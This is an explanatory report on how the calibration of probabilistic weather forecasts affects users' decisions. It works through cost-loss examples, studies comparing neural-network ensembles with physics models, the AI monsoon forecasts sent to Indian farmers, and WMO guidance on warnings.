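The cost-loss ratio $C/L$ is therefore the grower's threshold for acting. With a cost of 20 and a loss of 100, the grower should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. If the heaters would save only part of the crop, $L$ is the value of that part, so heaters that save 60 out of 100 raise the threshold to 33%. The rule gives the lowest average cost over many nights, but a grower who would be bankrupted by a single bad frost has good reason to act at a lower probability.

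Suppose the forecast gives a 10% chance of frost on nights when frost occurs 25% of the time. The grower with a threshold of 20% leaves the heaters off and loses 25 per night on average, 5 more than protection would have cost. The miscalibration doesn't affect a neighbour who can protect for 5 (a ratio of 0.05), because they would run the heaters at either probability. Nor does it affect one who would have to pay 50 (a ratio of 0.5), because they would leave the heaters off in both cases.

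In general, if the forecast states $p$ and the true probability is $q$, only users whose ratio lies between $p$ and $q$ make the wrong choice. Each of them loses

$$L\,\left|\,q - \frac{C}{L}\right|$$

per occasion. In the example, a grower with a ratio of 0.11 loses 14, and one with a ratio of 0.24 loses 1.

If users' cost-loss ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average harm would be $L(q-p)^2/2$. Apart from the factor $L/2$, this is the Brier score's penalty for miscalibration. The Brier score therefore rates forecasts as if every ratio were equally common, and the CRPS does the same across all temperature thresholds. Few people consider a protection that costs nearly as much as the damage, so most real users probably have low ratios and depend on small probabilities being right.

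### Small errors in spread and the risk of frost

Small probabilities are also the most sensitive to errors in spread. Suppose the central forecast is 5 °C and the errors follow a bell curve. The table gives the chance that the temperature falls below various thresholds for each of two standard deviations.

| Temperature below | Standard deviation 1 °C | Standard deviation 2 °C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
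| 5 °C | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 4 °C | 16% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 3 °C | 2.3% | 16% | 7 |
| 2 °C | 0.13% | 6.7% | about 50 |
| 1 °C | 0.003% | 2.3% | about 700 |

If a forecast gives a normal distribution with a mean of 5 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, but the true standard deviation is 2 °C, a grower whose crop suffers below 2 °C would put the risk at about one in 740 when it is really one in 15. If protecting the crop costs 1 and failing to protect it in the cold costs 100, the grower does nothing and loses 6.7 on average instead of paying 1.

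A less overconfident forecast can also mislead. If its standard deviation is 20% too small (1.6 °C instead of 2 °C), its 90% intervals still cover 81% of observations. But it gives a 3.0% chance of the temperature falling below 2 °C, less than half the true 6.7%.

Users with very low cost-loss ratios are also limited by the size of the ensemble. The smallest nonzero probability that 50 members can give is 2%. When the true chance of frost is 1%, in about 60% of cases no member of a perfect 50-member ensemble predicts frost. These users need a much larger ensemble, or a smooth curve fitted to the members.

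### Relative economic value

Relative economic value measures how much money a forecast saves a particular user. To calculate it, an analyst first counts the outcomes that follow from acting on the forecast. *MW-Nowcast*, a 2026 paper on a system that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, gives the average expense as

$$E_f = \frac{(\text{hits} + \text{false alarms})\,C + \text{misses}\times L}{\text{all occasions}}$$

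The analyst then compares this expense with two others. A user who knows only the long-term frequency $s$ of the event either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper, and so pays $E_c = \min(C, sL)$. A user with perfect forecasts protects only when the event is coming and pays $E_p = sC$. The relative economic value is

$$V = \frac{E_c - E_f}{E_c - E_p}$$

Relative economic value is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that saves no money compared with relying on the long-term frequency. Suppose frost occurs on 10 of 100 nights, and a yes-or-no forecast gives 8 hits, 2 misses and 7 false alarms. If protection costs 20 per night and each unprotected frost causes a loss of 100, a user who follows the forecast pays 5 per night on average. A user relying on the long-term frequency would never protect and would lose 10 per night on average, while one with perfect forecasts would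 pay 2. The forecast therefore saves 5 of a possible 8, a value of 0.63.

Some other growers would save money by ignoring the same forecast. Frost came on 8 of the 15 nights after a "yes" (53%) and on 2 of the 85 nights after a "no" (2.4%). A grower with a ratio above 0.53 therefore shouldn't protect even after a "yes", and one with a ratio below 0.024 should protect even after a "no".

Following a calibrated forecast costs no more on average than ignoring it and relying on the event's long-term frequency. The long-term frequency leads the user to take the same action every time, whereas a calibrated forecast lets the user choose the action with the lower average cost for each stated probability. If following the forecast costs more over many cases, its stated probabilities are wrong.

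However, some versions of the measure hide this fault. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) tries every probability threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the highest value. If a system always states half the true probability, this search selects a 10% threshold for a user with a ratio of 0.2, and the system scores as well as if its probabilities were correct. A user who follows the cost-loss rule acts at a stated 20% instead and does worse. A high value calculated this way shows that the forecast contains useful information, but not that users can act on the stated probabilities.

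### One forecast against an ensemble

Almeida and colleagues used the stricter version, in which the user acts on the probability as stated. They compared the original Aardvark network, which makes single forecasts directly from observations, with the 49-member ensemble they built from it. The events were values of six variables in 2018 that were above the local 90th percentile or below the 10th.

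One day ahead, users gained from the single forecast only if their cost-loss ratio was between roughly 0.06 and 0.56. For the ensemble, the range was 0.01 to 0.89. As in the frost example, the single forecast's range implies that the event followed roughly 56% of its "yes" forecasts and 6% of its "no" forecasts. Growers who can protect for 3% of the loss would do better to protect every time than to follow the single forecast.

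The gap widened with lead time. At ten days, the ensemble's highest value for any ratio averaged 0.32 across the variables, compared with 0.07 for the single forecast. The ensemble was also better for temperature at weather stations, where its highest value one day ahead was about 0.7, compared with 0.47 for the single forecast. For unusually warm temperatures in West Africa, where stations are sparse, the ensemble's highest value was 0.37 and the single forecast's was 0.06. The difference was much smaller for strong winds at stations, 0.34 against 0.23, and from day seven neither forecast had any value.

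The comparison is somewhat biased towards the ensemble, because Almeida and colleagues treated the single forecast as a probability of 0 or 1. A weather service could instead use the errors of past forecasts to turn it into probabilities, as Australia's Bureau of Meteorology did with ECMWF's network. The results are good evidence that issuing probabilities is very valuable, but they don't show that only an ensemble can supply them.

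### Decision calibration

Many decisions involve more than two actions or more gradual damage. Raeth and Ludwig handle these with a cost function $c(a,y)$, the cost of taking action $a$ when the weather turns out to be $y$. The user chooses the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast, and the cost-loss rule is a special case. They then measure two things:

- The observed cost is what the user actually pays, on average, after choosing this way.
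- The cost gap is the difference between the cost that the forecast led the user to expect and the observed cost.

A forecast is decision-calibrated if the average loss expected from acting on its probabilities matches the average loss observed. The probabilities need to be accurate only where they affect the decision. A grower deciding whether to protect crops from frost, for example, doesn't need accurate odds of 22 °C versus 25 °C.

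Raeth and Ludwig compared ArchesWeatherGen, the French network that did well on heat records, with ECMWF's physics ensemble on three tasks. Both supplied 50 members for every forecast in 2021, up to 15 days ahead, on a coarse 1.5° grid over Europe.

In the frost task, plants die at or below a threshold temperature and are safe 3 °C above it, with damage increasing steadily in between. The thresholds ranged from −4 °C for hardy crops to 4 °C for sensitive ones. Failing to protect the plants leads to a loss of up to $10r$, and protecting them unnecessarily leads to a loss of up to $10(1-r)$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. The user should therefore protect the plants when the expected share of damage exceeds $1-r$. An $r$ of 0.6 corresponds to a cost-loss ratio of 0.4.

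The heat task has the same design, with thresholds from 30 to 38 °C, and represents a public health agency deciding whether to protect vulnerable people. In the wind task, a power company either promises an amount of electricity, in steps of 10% of capacity, or switches its turbines off. It earns more for a larger promise but pays a penalty for any shortfall.

The network and the physics ensemble were similar for temperature on the ordinary measures, CRPS and PIT histograms, although the network was more overconfident. The table compares them on the decision tasks.

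| Task | Cost gap of the network | Observed cost of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, low thresholds, 15 days ahead | up to 19% smaller | up to 15% lower |
| Frost, high thresholds, 15 days ahead | up to 15% larger | up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high thresholds, 10 days ahead | up to 18% smaller | up to 9% lower |
| Wind power | small differences in both directions | slightly lower |

The forecast that was better for a hardy crop was therefore worse for a sensitive crop at the same places and on the same nights. For heat, the network's advantage was also larger around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. Bias probably doesn't explain the changes in ranking, because the PIT histograms showed no systematic bias at 10 to 15 days and the differences remained when both kinds of mistake cost the same.

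In the wind task, the rankings stayed closer to the CRPS rankings. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this is because the company's decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds. A simple version of the problem supports their explanation. If the company earns 1 for each unit promised and pays $u$ for each unit missing, its best promise is the level that output will fall short of with probability $1/u$. The penalties of 2 to 4 that they tested would put this between the 50th and the 25th percentile, well inside the forecast distribution, whereas a frost decision can depend on the distribution's far edge.

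In one case in the wind task, the forecast with the better scores had the larger cost gap. Electricity companies trade mostly one day ahead, and at that lead time the physics ensemble had a slightly better CRPS and spread-skill ratio. But the network had the smaller cost gap when the penalty was highest, possibly because the physics ensemble slightly overestimated the wind, which would lead companies to promise too much electricity.

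The observed costs are better evidence than the cost gaps. Raeth and Ludwig average the absolute gap for each forecast so that errors can't cancel. But this average can be above zero even when a forecast gives the true probability, and it can be smaller for an overconfident forecast. Suppose an unprotected frost costs 100, its true probability is 30%, and the user's ratio is 0.5, so the user doesn't protect. With a forecast of 30%, the user expects a cost of 30. The actual cost is 100 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, so the average gap is 42. With a forecast that rules out frost, the average gap is only 30. The network was the more overconfident system in the frost task, so this effect may explain part of its smaller gap. Observed cost is a proper score, so it doesn't have this flaw, and it changed direction between crops in the same way as the gap.

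The study's second weakness is that it scores the network against ERA5 and the physics ensemble against HRES-fc0, so the two systems were tested on slightly different frosts. Because the thresholds are fixed, a small average difference between the two records changes how often damage occurs, which may explain some of the cost difference. Raeth and Ludwig also invented the cost functions because they found no published ones, and they note that companies and governments may prefer to keep theirs private. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what any real grower would save, but they do support testing forecasts on the user's own decision and costs before choosing one.

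### Forecasting the quantity that matters

The frost task uses the temperature at midnight UTC, but a grower needs to know the lowest temperature of the night. Most networks produce a snapshot every 6 or 12 hours, and the coldest moment usually falls between two of them. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Salient point out in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* that the lowest snapshot temperature can never be below the true minimum. Estimates based on snapshots are therefore too warm on average, even if the network forecasts every snapshot perfectly.

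The effect on probabilities can be large. Suppose the colder snapshot has a forecast of 3 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and the true minimum is usually 1 °C colder than forecast. The snapshot implies a 2.3% chance of frost, but the real chance is about 9%. Checking the coverage of the snapshots would not reveal this error.

Salient's network, GEM-2, advances the weather one day at a time. At each step it predicts the day's minimums and maximums directly, alongside the state of the atmosphere, but doesn't feed these extremes into the next step. Rauba and colleagues report that in the company's own tests, GEM-2 matches or exceeds GenCast and FGN on scores that focus on extremes, with at most a quarter as many runs of the network per forecast. Post-processing fitted to measured minimums would remove much of the same bias.

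### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

The largest known use of neural-network probabilities by individual decision-makers was in India in 2025. Each week, a programme led by the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent local forecasts of the start of the monsoon to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, describe how they designed the forecasts.

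A farmer who plants after the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. The team therefore defined monsoon onset as the first substantial five-day wet spell not followed by a ten-day dry spell within the next 30 days. Farmers differ in how much risk they can accept. A 30% chance that the first rains are a false start may be too much for a household that lives entirely on its harvest, but acceptable to one with a salary or irrigation. The programme sent probabilities because a message saying only that the monsoon isn't expected within two weeks would leave both households without this number.

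The team had to show that the forecasts were better than what farmers already knew. Researchers commonly compare onset forecasts with the historical dates, but this baseline ignores something every farmer can see, which is whether the rains have started. The team's evolving-expectations model corrects for it:

$$P(\text{onset next week} \mid \text{not yet}) = \frac{P(\text{onset next week})}{P(\text{onset after today})}$$

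In one area of central India, historical dates give a 9% chance of monsoon onset in the week after 26 June. If the rains haven't arrived by then, the chance rises to 42%, because only about a fifth of the historical distribution lies after that date.

The farmers' baseline, a simple model that contains no weather forecast, beat the raw, overconfident probabilities from NeuralGCM, Google's combination of physics equations and neural networks. Calibrating NeuralGCM helped, but the baseline was still better on some measures at longer lead times. Aitken and colleagues concluded that the networks' forecasts alone were not good enough to send out for more than a week ahead.

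The team sent out a blended forecast instead. A regression combines the evolving-expectations probabilities with rainfall forecasts from NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS to estimate the chance that onset will come in each of the next four weeks, or later. Fitting the regression to past onsets also calibrates these probabilities. The regression can give a forecast wet spell less weight at a time of year when dry spells often follow. This helps because neural networks can't forecast rain well enough 45 or 60 days ahead to rule out a later dry spell directly.

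For 2000 to 2024, the team predicted each year with a regression fitted to the other years. The blend was well calibrated. Its Brier score for the first week was about 15% better than the farmers' baseline, and it kept some advantage out to four weeks. For 1965 to 1978, the advantage was smaller and lasted three weeks. These figures may slightly overstate the blend's skill, because the team chose areas partly because the networks performed well there, and the networks had trained on many of the test years.

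In the unusual 2025 season, the monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled from 29 May for more than two weeks. The blend scored about 20% better than the historical dates, mainly because the historical dates did badly that year. It also beat the farmers' baseline. But this is one season, and the forecasts went out for only 28 grid cells, each about 200 km wide. In seven of them, the rains had started before the first message, and in five others a forecast went out one to three days after the onset.

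### Who depends on calibration most

An experienced user can work around a miscalibrated forecast. A grower who knows from past records that frost occurs 25% of the time when this system forecasts 10% can run the heaters and lose nothing from the miscalibration. A grid operator can have its own staff recalibrate the probabilities. A farmer receiving a first message from a new programme has no records and probably assumes that the stated probability is accurate.

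Aitken and colleagues analyse mathematically how forecasts affect two kinds of farmers. Some combine a forecast correctly with what they already know, and new information can only help them on average. Others adopt the forecast as their own belief. The proof that none of these farmers is worse off requires the forecast to be calibrated and to include the information they assume the forecaster has already used.

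Without the second condition, a calibrated forecast can leave people worse off than no forecast. Suppose preparing for the monsoon costs 20, and being unprepared when it arrives costs 100. A farmer sees that the rains are late, estimates a 42% chance that they will start in a given week, and prepares. If an official message based on historical dates gives 9%, a farmer who trusts it does nothing and pays 42 on average instead of 20. The 9% is calibrated in the sense that the monsoon starts in that week in about 9% of all years. Everyone in the same grid cell receives the same number, so they all make the mistake in the same week.

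### Losses and missed warnings

No published case appears to show that an overconfident neural-network forecast caused a loss or a missed warning. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts are safe. Few public warnings rest on a network alone, because most national services still run physics-based models alongside the networks. Companies that lose money on a forecast also have little reason to report it.

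A loss of this kind is also hard to recognise, because frost can follow a perfectly calibrated forecast that gave it a 10% chance. Aitken and colleagues describe a similar problem with experiments. If a programme tells farmers that a flood has an 80% chance and no flood comes, even a very large trial that season would record only the cost of precautions. They propose counting how many farmers change their plans instead. Their proof that a changed decision means a benefit assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, but overconfident forecasts change decisions too.

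The case that comes closest to a late warning is the blizzard that hit New York in February 2026. Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) reports that by two days before the storm, the main US physics model, the GFS, had consistently predicted a major hit, while neural-network systems gave less certain forecasts. Many forecasters distrusted the GFS because of its past performance and because its forecast was an outlier. They waited until Friday afternoon to announce that parts of New York could get more than a foot of snow.

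*How AI Beat the Old Guard* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same storm. On 17 February, five days ahead, ECMWF's AIFS forecast significant snow for the New York area from Sunday into Monday, while ECMWF's physics model forecast no storm. Both accounts can be right, since they describe different days and different models. The networks' forecasts were not overconfident about a mild outcome in either account. If anything, Bloomberg's complaint is that they were too uncertain, and uncertainty two days before a storm may be justified.

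A single good hurricane season is weak evidence that a model's probabilities are reliable, because it has too few hurricanes to show whether landfall happens about 10% of the time when the model gives it a 10% chance. This applies to the 2025 season, which *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), from the South Florida television station WPLG Local 10, calls a coming-of-age story for neural-network models.

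### Official guidance on warnings

Members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, agreed in October 2025 to build neural networks into the global forecasting infrastructure (*World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*, 2025). They also agreed that the networks must complement existing methods and not replace them. In their resolution, they recognised that considerable difficulties remain with local high-impact weather, and that developers must address these and test the networks before operational use.

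The following month, WMO (2025) published a call to governments, companies and researchers that stresses the importance of a "single official and authoritative voice" for each country's weather service. This also matters for decisions, because conflicting probabilities from several apps could leave people unsure which to act on.

WMO's *Artificial intelligence* warns that neural networks may perform worse in rare events, in regions with few observations and in conditions unlike their training data. Human experts remain responsible for interpreting the uncertainty and turning forecasts into action. In a pilot project in Malawi, forecasters run a Norwegian network themselves, compare its forecasts with their existing ones and judge whether it is useful for early warnings.

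National bodies give similar advice. The UK Met Office expects future systems to blend networks with physics-based models because networks may struggle with rare or extreme events. The Royal Statistical Society's *CCTF publish new explainer* describes physics-based models as more reliable for local detail, such as rain in a small valley, and for extremes absent from the training data. This advice fits what Zhang and colleagues found for networks that make single forecasts. But it is too broad for heat, because newer ensemble networks gave better probabilities for record temperatures in 2022 than ECMWF's physics ensemble.

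Public distrust of AI forecasts is a separate problem. The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about 78% of people surveyed thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, while 45% expected future AI forecasts to be. A user who ignores a correct 25% frost risk because it came from AI loses as much as one who believes an incorrect forecast of 10%.

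None of this advice specifies how well calibrated a network must be before a weather service uses it to support a warning. WMO calls for rigorous verification and says its expert groups are developing ways to compare systems on skill, physical consistency, robustness, and performance across regions and events. These criteria don't include calibration, although any service that issues warnings above a fixed probability depends on it.
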